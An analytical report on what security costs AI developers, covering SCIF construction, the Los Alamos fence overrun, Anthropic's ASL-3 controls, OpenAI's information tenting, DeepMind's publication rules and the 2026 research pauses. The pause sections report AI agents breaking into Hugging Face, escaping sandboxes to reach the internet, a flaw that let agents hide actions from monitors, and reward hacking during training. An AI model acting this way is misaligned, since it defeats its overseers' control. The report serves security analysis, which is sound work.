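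Planners who start from a standard price list can also miss some of the extra cost. The Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) includes conduits and racks for alarms in the price of an ordinary building, but not the cost of installing the alarm system or of cybersecurity.

Older prices may also understate current costs because the rules have become stricter. The government revised its SCIF standard in March 2025, and lawyers described the new building provisions as the largest change in 15 years, according to Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*. Mondaq's *Leasing SCIF Space* lists shielded cables, power filters and honeycomb steel panels on all sides among the materials needed to contain computer signals. Defence contractors have four or five years to comply, and many will have to alter rooms that met the previous standard.

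### An office for 500 researchers

Suppose an AI developer moves 500 researchers into one SCIF and obtains a top-secret clearance for each of them. Estimating the cost requires several assumptions, because government price lists do not cover AI companies.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 200 square feet per person, 100,000 in total | Assumption |
| Ordinary office, 2012 prices | $252.40 per square foot | U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, sample calculation |
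| Extra for a SCIF above 50,000 square feet | 150 per cent, or 230 per cent with shielding | U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, added up for the lowest threat category |
| Building prices since 2012 | Doubled | Assumption |
| Time to clear one person | 206 days | Government figure in Homeland Security Newswire |
| Pay, shares and benefits | $1 million per researcher per year | Assumption |
| One frontier data centre | $40 billion with its processors, $12 billion without | Assumption |

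The extra cost then comes to the following amounts.

| | Without radio shielding | With radio shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Special construction, 2012 prices | $18 million | $35 million |
| Security administration, 2012 prices | $20 million | $23 million |
| Total, 2012 prices | $38 million | $58 million |
| Total if prices have doubled | $76 million | $116 million |

The $116 million figure is probably too high, because the ordinary price in the sample applies to a small space and larger buildings usually cost less per square foot. At Plante Moran's rate of $500 per square foot, the whole SCIF would cost $50 million. That total includes what an ordinary office would have cost, but the rate may leave out the building around the secure area. Closer supervision of the builders would add about $20 million if officials put the site in the highest threat category.

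Even the high figure for the extra building cost is only 0.3 per cent of the cost of the $40 billion data centre, and it would be little more than 1 per cent if the data centre cost $10 billion. It is 23 per cent of the researchers' annual pay of $500 million, or nearly three months' pay. If the rooms last ten years, the cost is about 2 per cent of pay each year.

The clearance delay is more expensive. If all 500 researchers started the process on the same day and could do nothing useful until it ended, the company would lose 282 person-years, worth $282 million. In practice they would keep working outside the secure rooms. If they were half as productive there, the loss would be $141 million, still more than the extra cost of the building. If clearance took 114 days, the government's goal, that loss would fall to $78 million. The government normally clears only American citizens, so some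 of the 500 might never be able to work in the secure rooms.

After the first move, the company would lose working time only from new staff. If 100 people joined each year and each worked at half speed for 206 days, it would lose about $28 million annually. It could reduce this loss by starting the checks before people joined, or by giving newcomers work that does not need secret information.

If each researcher spends five extra minutes a day at the phone lockers and doors, the company loses about 1 per cent of each eight-hour day, worth about $5 million a year. A developer could reasonably pay for more lockers and wider entrances to save a few of those minutes. None of these figures includes abandoned experiments.

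### The fence around Technical Area 55

These estimates assume that construction goes to plan. Los Alamos National Laboratory had much more trouble when it replaced the fences, entrances and alarms around Technical Area 55, where it stores and works with plutonium. This was the second phase of the Nuclear Materials Safeguards and Security Upgrades Project. The fullest account is *NNSA's Management of the $245 Million Nuclear Materials Safeguards and Security Upgrades* (2014), by the Energy Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General.

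The work began in 2009 with an estimated cost of $245 million. The laboratory first planned to hire a single contractor, but the offers exceeded the government's estimate, so it divided the project into five contracts. The new bids were so favourable that the NNSA cut the estimate to $213 million in April 2011. Construction was to finish in September 2012 and system testing by January 2013.

The north fence had problems because its design was out of date. A 2007 survey had found enough soil to support the fence, but the ground then eroded and nobody updated the design. The laboratory ordered a retaining wall. After construction began, officials discovered that the foundations lay in the path of a pipe carrying radioactive liquid waste and that the project needed a second wall.

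This unplanned wall added $11.7 million, and about three-quarters of that came from its effects on other contracts. One builder received $1.7 million because it could not start work in the area until the wall was finished. Extra security during the delay cost $4.2 million.

The new vehicle entrance was finished 16 months late. Its design had left out some of the detection equipment, and drivers would have had to cross outgoing traffic to reach the badge reader. Fixing these problems cost $2.6 million.

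Engineers found the worst fault in September 2012, when they tested part of the alarm system. The drawings contained conflicting instructions, and a contractor had installed the underground cable ducts incorrectly. Fibre-optic cables that should have been separate ran together, so damage in one place could have disabled several security systems. The laboratory had found and corrected the same mistake in one section in 2011 but had not checked the next section.

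The laboratory suspended the project in October 2012. Three months later it raised the cost estimate to $254 million and moved completion to December 2013. The DOE Office of Inspector General put the overrun at $41 million and the delay at nearly a year. By September 2013 the NNSA was forecasting another two months. An NNSA notice hosted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, gives June 2012 as the original completion date. Counting from that date, the project was at least a year and a half late.

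The NNSA disputed the $41 million overrun. It wanted to compare the final estimate with the original $245 million and subtract $10 million that the laboratory's contractor had agreed to pay. By that method, the project cost $1 million less than planned. The auditors replied that the builders were delivering only the work in the $213 million plan. The overrun is 19 per cent of that plan. The auditors' comparison is better if the smaller budget covered less work. The contractor's payment reduced the government's bill but not the cost of building the fence.

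Senior officials had little warning because the project's records were unreliable. In January 2012 the reporting system listed no activities as more than 90 days late, and in February it listed nearly 1,300. Shortly before the suspension, the NNSA's head was told that the project had $22.7 million in reserve. The auditors later calculated that it had been $21.6 million short.

Much of this came from ordinary bad management. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2019) cited an internal assessment that found the contractor had repeatedly executed building projects poorly, including ones unrelated to security. Overruns are also common at the NNSA. In 2026 the GAO found that two buildings at one site accounted for most of the overrun on the agency's major projects under construction, but that seven other projects had exceeded or would exceed their original budgets by more than 20 per cent. An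 AI company with better builders might avoid most of the extra $41 million.

Some of the difficulty, however, comes from retrofitting. Builders on an old site may find unexpected pipes, and the owner has to protect the site by other means until the new system works. At a nuclear site in Nevada, the cost of a new security system had reached $35.3 million, four times the initial figure, when money ran out in May 2014. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Audit cites costly missteps in security project at Nevada nuclear complex* reported that the site was relying on its outdated system and backup measures in the meantime, and that the new one was not expected to be finished until September 2019.

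According to the Los Alamos audit, the NNSA moved $31 million from elsewhere to finish the project, money that could have paid for other urgent needs. The audit does not estimate how much research the project delayed.

### Security's share of a data centre

Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, estimates that commercial data centres spend 5 per cent or less of their construction budgets on physical security, and that large companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1 per cent. An older rule of thumb was 1 to 1.5 per cent. Dunton argues that the budgets are too small. She manages a security company, and her publisher, the Security Industry Association, is a trade body whose members sell security equipment and services. Her figures draw on the views of manufacturers, installers and operators, and she cites no survey.

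This budget covers land, the building, power, cooling and fire protection, but not the computers. Those items come to $12 billion in the worked example, so 5 per cent would be $600 million and 1 per cent would be $120 million. The $600 million would be 1.5 per cent of the full $40 billion.

The usual security budget pays for fences, gates, cameras, alarms and door controls. These are meant to keep out trespassers and thieves, but they often work poorly. Dunton describes cameras mounted 18 feet up that are supposed to recognise faces, and perimeter systems that do not work until after the data centre has opened. Companies that cut the security budget late in the design often pay to retrofit the same equipment.

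A state agency could also recruit a technician, tamper with equipment before delivery or pick up signals from outside the walls. For its top security level, RAND assumes that such an attacker might spend up to $1 billion on one operation, more than the entire $600 million. Protection would require radio shielding, vetted builders, checks on suppliers and isolated networks, most of which an ordinary data centre does not buy. Operators often open one hall while construction continues next door, so a developer worried about spies would have to vet those builders as well or wait until they had left.

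The Army Corps' percentages for offices do not apply to data centres either. Shielding a hall makes the walls more expensive, but not the transformers or cooling plant, which account for much of the budget. A developer would have to estimate the cost of each measure separately.

The fence may be one of the easier parts to afford, since the Los Alamos perimeter, at $254 million, would cost about 2 per cent of the assumed $12 billion. A large data-centre site might need a longer fence, but even twice the price would fit within the usual 5 per cent.

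## Access limits and internal secrecy at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind since 2025

Rules about which files researchers may open, which colleagues they may talk to and what they may publish can affect them all day, while fences and shielded walls hardly affect them once they are at their desks. Anthropic has described some of its rules in public documents. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025.

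Neither Anthropic's documents nor the press reports on OpenAI and Google DeepMind include measurements of the effect on research output. Anthropic came closest in 2026, when it built a small secure environment partly to test how much productivity it would lose, but its public account of the test contains no figures.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In 2025 the policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs, as models became more dangerous. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed ASL-3.

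Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include measures that block dangerous answers to users and measures that protect the model weights from theft. The weight protections change how Anthropic's own staff work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Company devices block programs that are not on an approved list, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews.

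Anthropic claimed that the new rules for changing code did not significantly slow its engineers down. It used Claude to help review routine changes, which saved reviewers some time. Anthropic gave no figures and published the claim in the month it activated the standard, when staff may have had little experience of the finished system. The claim also covers only the code rules. A researcher whose access to the weights expires during a long debugging session might lose more time than an engineer waiting for a review.

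About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected to need. RAND's benchmark for SL3 sets a similar minimum. The 5.2 per cent figure does not include any time other employees lost to security measures.

Anthropic also planned to allow fewer exceptions to its controls and fewer ways around them. Companies often grant exceptions because a rule interferes with someone's work, so a count of exceptions, with the reasons for them, would roughly show how much the controls hinder work, but Anthropic did not publish one.

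### How an egress limit gains time

Under an egress limit, the time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by the permitted rate. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025 and disclosed neither the rate nor the size of its weights. The table assumes weights of two terabytes (2,000 gigabytes).

| Data allowed out of the network | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast connection with no limit) | 27 minutes |
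| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (the cap in one of RAND's SL5 designs) | 40 months |

At one megabyte a second, copying 2,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 23 days. A thief might shorten this by storing each number in the weights less precisely. If that reduced the file to a quarter of its size, the copy would take less than six days. The limit only slows the theft, so the security team must still notice the unusual traffic and block it in time. In May 2025 Anthropic still expected to lower its limits further before they would make undetected theft very difficult.

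Most researchers would barely notice a limit of one megabyte a second. Exporting 10,000 test answers of two kilobytes each, or 20 megabytes in total, would take 20 seconds. If 500 researchers each exported 50 megabytes a day, they would use 25 gigabytes, less than a third of what the limit allows. They could still run any experiment and read any file inside the network.

Limits on what researchers can view also affect work that never leaves the network. A researcher may need permission to open a colleague's code, and cannot ask for a result they don't know exists. Szilard's group lost time this way during the Manhattan Project.

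Egress limits burden some teams. A team that moves training data or copies of a model between data centres may need to send far more than the cap allows. A developer also has to send answers to its customers, and a hundred million answers a day at two kilobytes each come to 200 gigabytes, more than twice the daily allowance in the example. The computers that serve customers also hold the weights, so they would need either a looser limit or a separate check on outgoing data.

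Setting up the limits also takes work. Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It said this had made it better at detecting and responding to attacks, so some of the effort would have been worthwhile even without the limits.

### Which employees ASL-3 has to stop

Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the standard had to stop. According to Anthropic's version log (2026), the earlier policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The 14 May 2025 version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

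In this policy, "sophisticated" describes an employee's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Everyone else is a basic insider, even an expert hacker. A researcher who knows nothing about hacking but can request an hour's access would count as sophisticated.

The revision let Anthropic meet ASL-3 without showing that its controls would stop the excluded staff from taking the weights, although two-party approval still applied to those staff. RAND's SL3 covers insiders such as a disgruntled employee, so a developer could meet the revised ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

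Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many people the exclusion covered. If it included everyone who worked with the weights outside a restricted interface, it might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals also often break into companies by taking over employees' accounts, so a standard meant to stop organised criminals is weaker if it does not have to withstand misuse of the accounts with the most access.

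One critic suspected that Anthropic had changed the wording because its controls did not meet the old version. The critic had no direct evidence and conceded that the company might have complied throughout, for example by using temporary measures that were too costly to keep. According to the critic, Anthropic defended the change by arguing that stolen weights added little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, the danger that had led it to activate ASL-3.

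When a reader asked why a company would resist stricter security, the same critic replied that security was hard and could make research less efficient. Examples were requiring a randomly chosen colleague to inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher does anything unusual with the weights, and keeping the office and data centre disconnected from the internet. The critic thought that stronger physical security would cause little difficulty.

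Both examples go beyond the ASL-3 controls that Anthropic described, and the critic gave no figure for either. The first could take a lot of staff time. If a researcher does ten such pieces of work a day and a colleague spends ten minutes inspecting each one, the inspections take 100 minutes, about a tenth of the pair's combined 16 hours. If the researcher cannot work during inspections, the loss doubles to about a fifth, and waiting for a colleague to become free would add more.

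In October 2024, Anthropic outlined a less burdensome approach: giving researchers easy-to-use tools that do not expose the weights. This would reduce the number of people who need access to the weights, and therefore the number of sophisticated insiders. The same non-binding plan included several levels of clearance for training techniques. These would limit who could view the techniques, which could slow even researchers who never access the weights.

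### Anthropic's policy and security tests in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The research organisation GovAI analysed the February version in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and counts these protections among the steps Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do.

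Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. They include security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic says a developer should also show that even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This requirement would cover the insiders that Anthropic excluded in 2025, and would probably require strong compartmentalisation and monitoring.

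Anthropic will not commit to these recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument depends on how long the protections would take to add, which the policy does not estimate.

In February 2026, Anthropic proposed simulating its main ways of working "under extreme security" at a very small scale, according to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its plans. The simulation was to include isolated networks with a few controlled remote connections, and physical security to match. One aim was to learn "what the productivity impact would be".

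Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary cost analysis by 15 May. On 5 May it postponed this to 30 September so that the staff could work on more immediate security improvements. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

By October Anthropic had built the prototype. It had put most of its effort into environments where it ran workloads to test how much productivity would fall, and had given physical security little attention. It had also begun using controls from its inventory and planned to move inference, the running of finished models, into isolated environments soon.

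This plan may be consistent with the doubts it expressed in May. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research, because requests and answers can pass through a narrow channel and the software changes less often. A researcher may need a new program from the internet several times a week.

The prototype should let Anthropic calculate a slowdown factor for some tasks by running the same workload inside and outside the secure environment. This would be better evidence than a company's impression of how fast its engineers work. But a small prototype would not show how much a company loses when hundreds of researchers need approvals at once, or when two teams stop sharing ideas. Anthropic omits some information from its public roadmap to protect secrets and avoid helping attackers, so it may have unreleased results.

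In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a list of major security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, it also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. These records could show how long staff wait for approvals, although Anthropic gives only security and oversight as reasons for keeping them.

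### OpenAI's closed groups

OpenAI has disclosed less about how its staff work. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened control of sensitive information and was vetting staff more closely. The report relied on several people close to OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. They said the effort began in 2024 and accelerated after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a rival model in January 2025.

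OpenAI called its practice of dividing staff into closed groups "information tenting". The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that employees could work only on projects they had clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so the practice predates DeepSeek's model.

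Tents can sharply reduce the number of pairs of staff who may discuss their work. Sixty researchers form 1,770 possible pairs. If a manager divides them into six tents of ten, only 270 pairs can still discuss their projects freely, a fall of 85 per cent. Most of the lost pairs would never have had a useful conversation, so research output would fall by much less than 85 per cent, but a manager cannot easily tell in advance which pairs matter.

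OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless somebody had approved a connection. Design & Reuse, an electronics industry site, calls this a "deny-by-default egress policy" and says it was meant to protect model weights. Wilkins calls it an air gap in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, although an air gap would not allow approved internet connections. Under a deny-by-default policy, a researcher who needs a new dataset or software library may wait once for approval and then work normally, whereas behind an air gap they would have to bring in every later update separately.

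An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was investing heavily in security and privacy and wanted to lead the industry, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. OpenAI also said that it was not responding to a particular breach. City AM mentions increased friction among staff but gives no example of a delayed project or an abandoned idea, so its report is not enough to estimate lost time.

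The new rules would also have done little about OpenAI's main complaint against DeepSeek. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI claimed DeepSeek had copied its models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, so neither tents nor offline computers would prevent this, though they could still protect the weights and unpublished techniques. A developer that wants to stop distillation has to monitor its customers, which need not slow its researchers.

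### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that a tougher review process at Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish AI research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* attributes this account to seven current and former research scientists. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers had to wait six months and that authors needed several approvals.

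Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Keeping new techniques secret protects algorithmic insights, but hiding poor test results mainly protects the company's reputation, so not all of the burden of these rules comes from security.

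DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company. This reply is consistent with the scientists' account, because a company can publish many papers and still delay the most valuable ones.

An embargo slows research differently from a tent because it applies after the experiment is finished, when colleagues inside the company may be able to use the result at once. The author loses time to reviews and may lose credit if a rival publishes the same idea during the six months. A researcher who expects this may choose a less sensitive subject or move to another employer.

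DeepMind's research restrictions also harm people outside the company. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports a European startup's complaint that the rules would stifle innovation. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* makes a similar point about the whole industry, where companies now keep research private that they might once have shared. DeepMind would also lose if its competitors published less, since its researchers learn from published work. Comparing how fast DeepMind's teams work before and after the rules would not measure any of these effects.

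### Researchers leaving DeepMind

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures that might show one drawback of the publication rules. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about two.

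DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers suggested that the rules might have made DeepMind less appealing.

Both comparisons start well before the Financial Times reported the rules in April 2025, so they cannot show whether the decline began earlier or became steeper afterwards. Quarterly figures for the year before and the year after the rules took effect would be more useful.

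Current and former employees also told Nolan of other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that could rise in value when those companies went public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 were suddenly building products for Google. DeepMind's model releases had also fallen behind schedule, but three engineers who spoke to Fortune (2026) blamed the company's failure to prioritise AI coding abilities.

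Over the 12 months to August 2026, specialists in language models and systems that combine text with other media made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6 per cent of those who joined. Publication rules could have caused this gap, since the embargo applied to some papers on generative AI, but rivals were also competing hardest for people with those skills.

DeepMind has also lost 13 of the 29 named authors of its paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The reported embargo targeted a different kind of research. DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other projects, including Gemini, and that may have given them a stronger reason to leave than the embargo did.

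Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, taking 25 per cent of them. In 2025, the year it activated ASL-3, it hired 22 people for each one who left. Its security rules evidently did not stop it from recruiting, though they may have put off some candidates. A fast-growing company with valuable shares could attract many researchers even if they disliked its rules.

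## Security pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and using other software. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests. Both companies stopped parts of their research while they made repairs, and OpenAI paused again in September.

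AI developers had built most of their security to prevent theft, but they now also had to contain their own models, which takes many of the same measures, such as isolated networks and restricted access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave at least rough dates for most of their pauses, and OpenAI measured how one pause changed its use of computing power.

### OpenAI in July and August

Most of the stops affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Agents learn from tasks that involve running code, so the developer has to give them a computer to work on, normally a sandbox, which is an environment closed off from other systems. If agents can get out of the sandbox, training them is itself a security risk. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, does not require tool use.

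On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran these environments for training, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). It restored the service with many more restrictions, and the computing power used for RL fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. Engineers then decided case by case what could resume.

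OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no exact dates, but the pause probably fell between 20 July and 6 August, when OpenAI used most of the computing power for its newest type of model to test the repairs. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

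The second stop concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release and that had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, a level that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities calls Critical. The company restricted work on Astra to its most secure research environments, and projects that did not meet the new requirements had to wait until engineers moved them. A significant number were still waiting on 18 August. Safety work had priority, so research on making the models more capable probably waited longest.

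OpenAI held back its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. The company called the run "planned" in August, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run "restarted", so it is unclear how much of it had taken place before the hold. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The September pause

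OpenAI's next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. The company announced it on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* treats those incidents as the reason for the pause. In October, OpenAI instead said it had paused because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days.

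During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws and services OpenAI had misconfigured. Engineers fixed these faults, and training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

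The pause led to useful repairs, but it also exposed gaps in the summer's work. The model got out only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company expected to need more pauses.

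Each day of the September pause may have reduced research output more than each day of the August pause, because OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. If the halt covered the models behind those agents, researchers lost their best tools for eight working days as well as their training runs, though they could presumably have used older models.

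### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar. It then halted outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cyber evaluations. These evaluations test how well a model can attack computers, often with its usual safeguards switched off.

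Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the external evaluations had resumed but does not give the date the halt began. If the halt began no earlier than the review, it lasted at most 39 days. Outside evaluators must now check that the sandbox is sealed before each test and monitor the model during the test, so every evaluation will take more work than it did before the halt.

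Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks that a model trains on, together with the software and scoring for those tasks. The company built an automatic detector that blocks escape attempts during evaluations, then had to modify it for training so that models would not learn to evade it. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until they could be reviewed or the detector improved.

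### Moving engineers to security

Anthropic says it transferred 150 product engineers to security in early April, after concluding that its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's defences were not keeping up with its growing use of agents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the transfer as part of Anthropic's response to the July incidents.

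Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers moved from pretraining and RL to security and safeguards, but Anthropic did not say how many. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this work, they contributed about 38 person-years. Most of that time came from product development, so the figure is a poor measure of lost research.

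The transfers in the autumn took more people from research. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from work on reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, to alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These people had been working directly on the company's next models.

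Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

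### The stops compared

OpenAI published no staff numbers for its pauses, but *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

| Activity stopped | Days | Staff moved | What continued | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on the latest models intended for release | 14 | No figure | Other research, products | OpenAI; Fortune |
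| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August; much of it still stopped after 11 days | No figure | RL on other models | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| OpenAI: largest RL run | Up to 39 | No figure | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| OpenAI: RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 | No figure | Security testing by agents | The Tribune |
| Anthropic: most new product features | Early April to early summer | About 150 engineers, some researchers | Training, with fewer researchers | Anthropic |
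| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Up to 39 | No figure | Internal evaluations, after a brief pause | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | No figure | Lower-risk RL | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next frontier model | At least 42 | Dozens, then more than 100 | Smaller-scale research | Mathur; UA.News |

Adding up the days would count some of them twice, because the stops overlapped.

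### Security and model behaviour

Some of the delays in 2026 had little to do with security. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The new model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A stronger sandbox would have contained the model without making it behave better for customers. OpenAI had also paused internal access to another model because it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

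Anthropic lost training time for similar reasons. In February it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to earn rewards without doing the tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. This freeze began at about the same time as the security effort, so the effects of the two on output would be hard to separate.

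Several pauses were only partly for security. OpenAI held back its largest RL run until it had a more secure training environment and more evidence that its models behaved as intended, so security accounts for only part of those 39 days. Anthropic's pretraining delay was also only partly for security, although the company mentioned only protecting the weights from theft in its prospectus of 26 October, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

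Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. The wait is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development too quickly. Researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI reassigned most of the processors freed by its August restrictions to other models. In the week after 7 August, it allocated 59.2 per cent fewer processors to Astra-class models and 17.2 per cent more to other models. OpenAI calculated that the increase offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.

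These figures are consistent only if the other models had nearly three times as many processors as Astra before the restriction. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent, but the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Someone looking only at how busy the processors were would hardly have noticed the restriction.

These figures cover only the RL work that OpenAI analysed, and the July shutdown had already lowered the starting point. They also measure computing rather than discoveries. An experiment on an older model may teach researchers something they can use on Astra, or it may be one they had previously thought not worth running.

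Finding other work for idle processors could still save a lot of money. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed $3 an hour each, leaving 100,000 processors idle for two weeks would cost the company about $101 million. If it found other work for 85 per cent of them, it would lose about $15 million. OpenAI has said only that meeting the new standards involved "great cost and delays". Experts told Fortune that it had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in, which was a separate expense.

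The new monitoring will continue to cost money after the pauses. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the models it monitors. If a team's budget stays the same and computing power limits its work, each monitored project takes about 1.2 times as long. OpenAI's two general pauses of RL on its top models lasted a total of 25 days. If the company lost all such work on those days, the slowdown factor for 2026 would be 1.07, near the low end of the estimates for the Los Alamos stand-down. The permanent monitoring may therefore slow some research more than the pauses did.

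### Release dates

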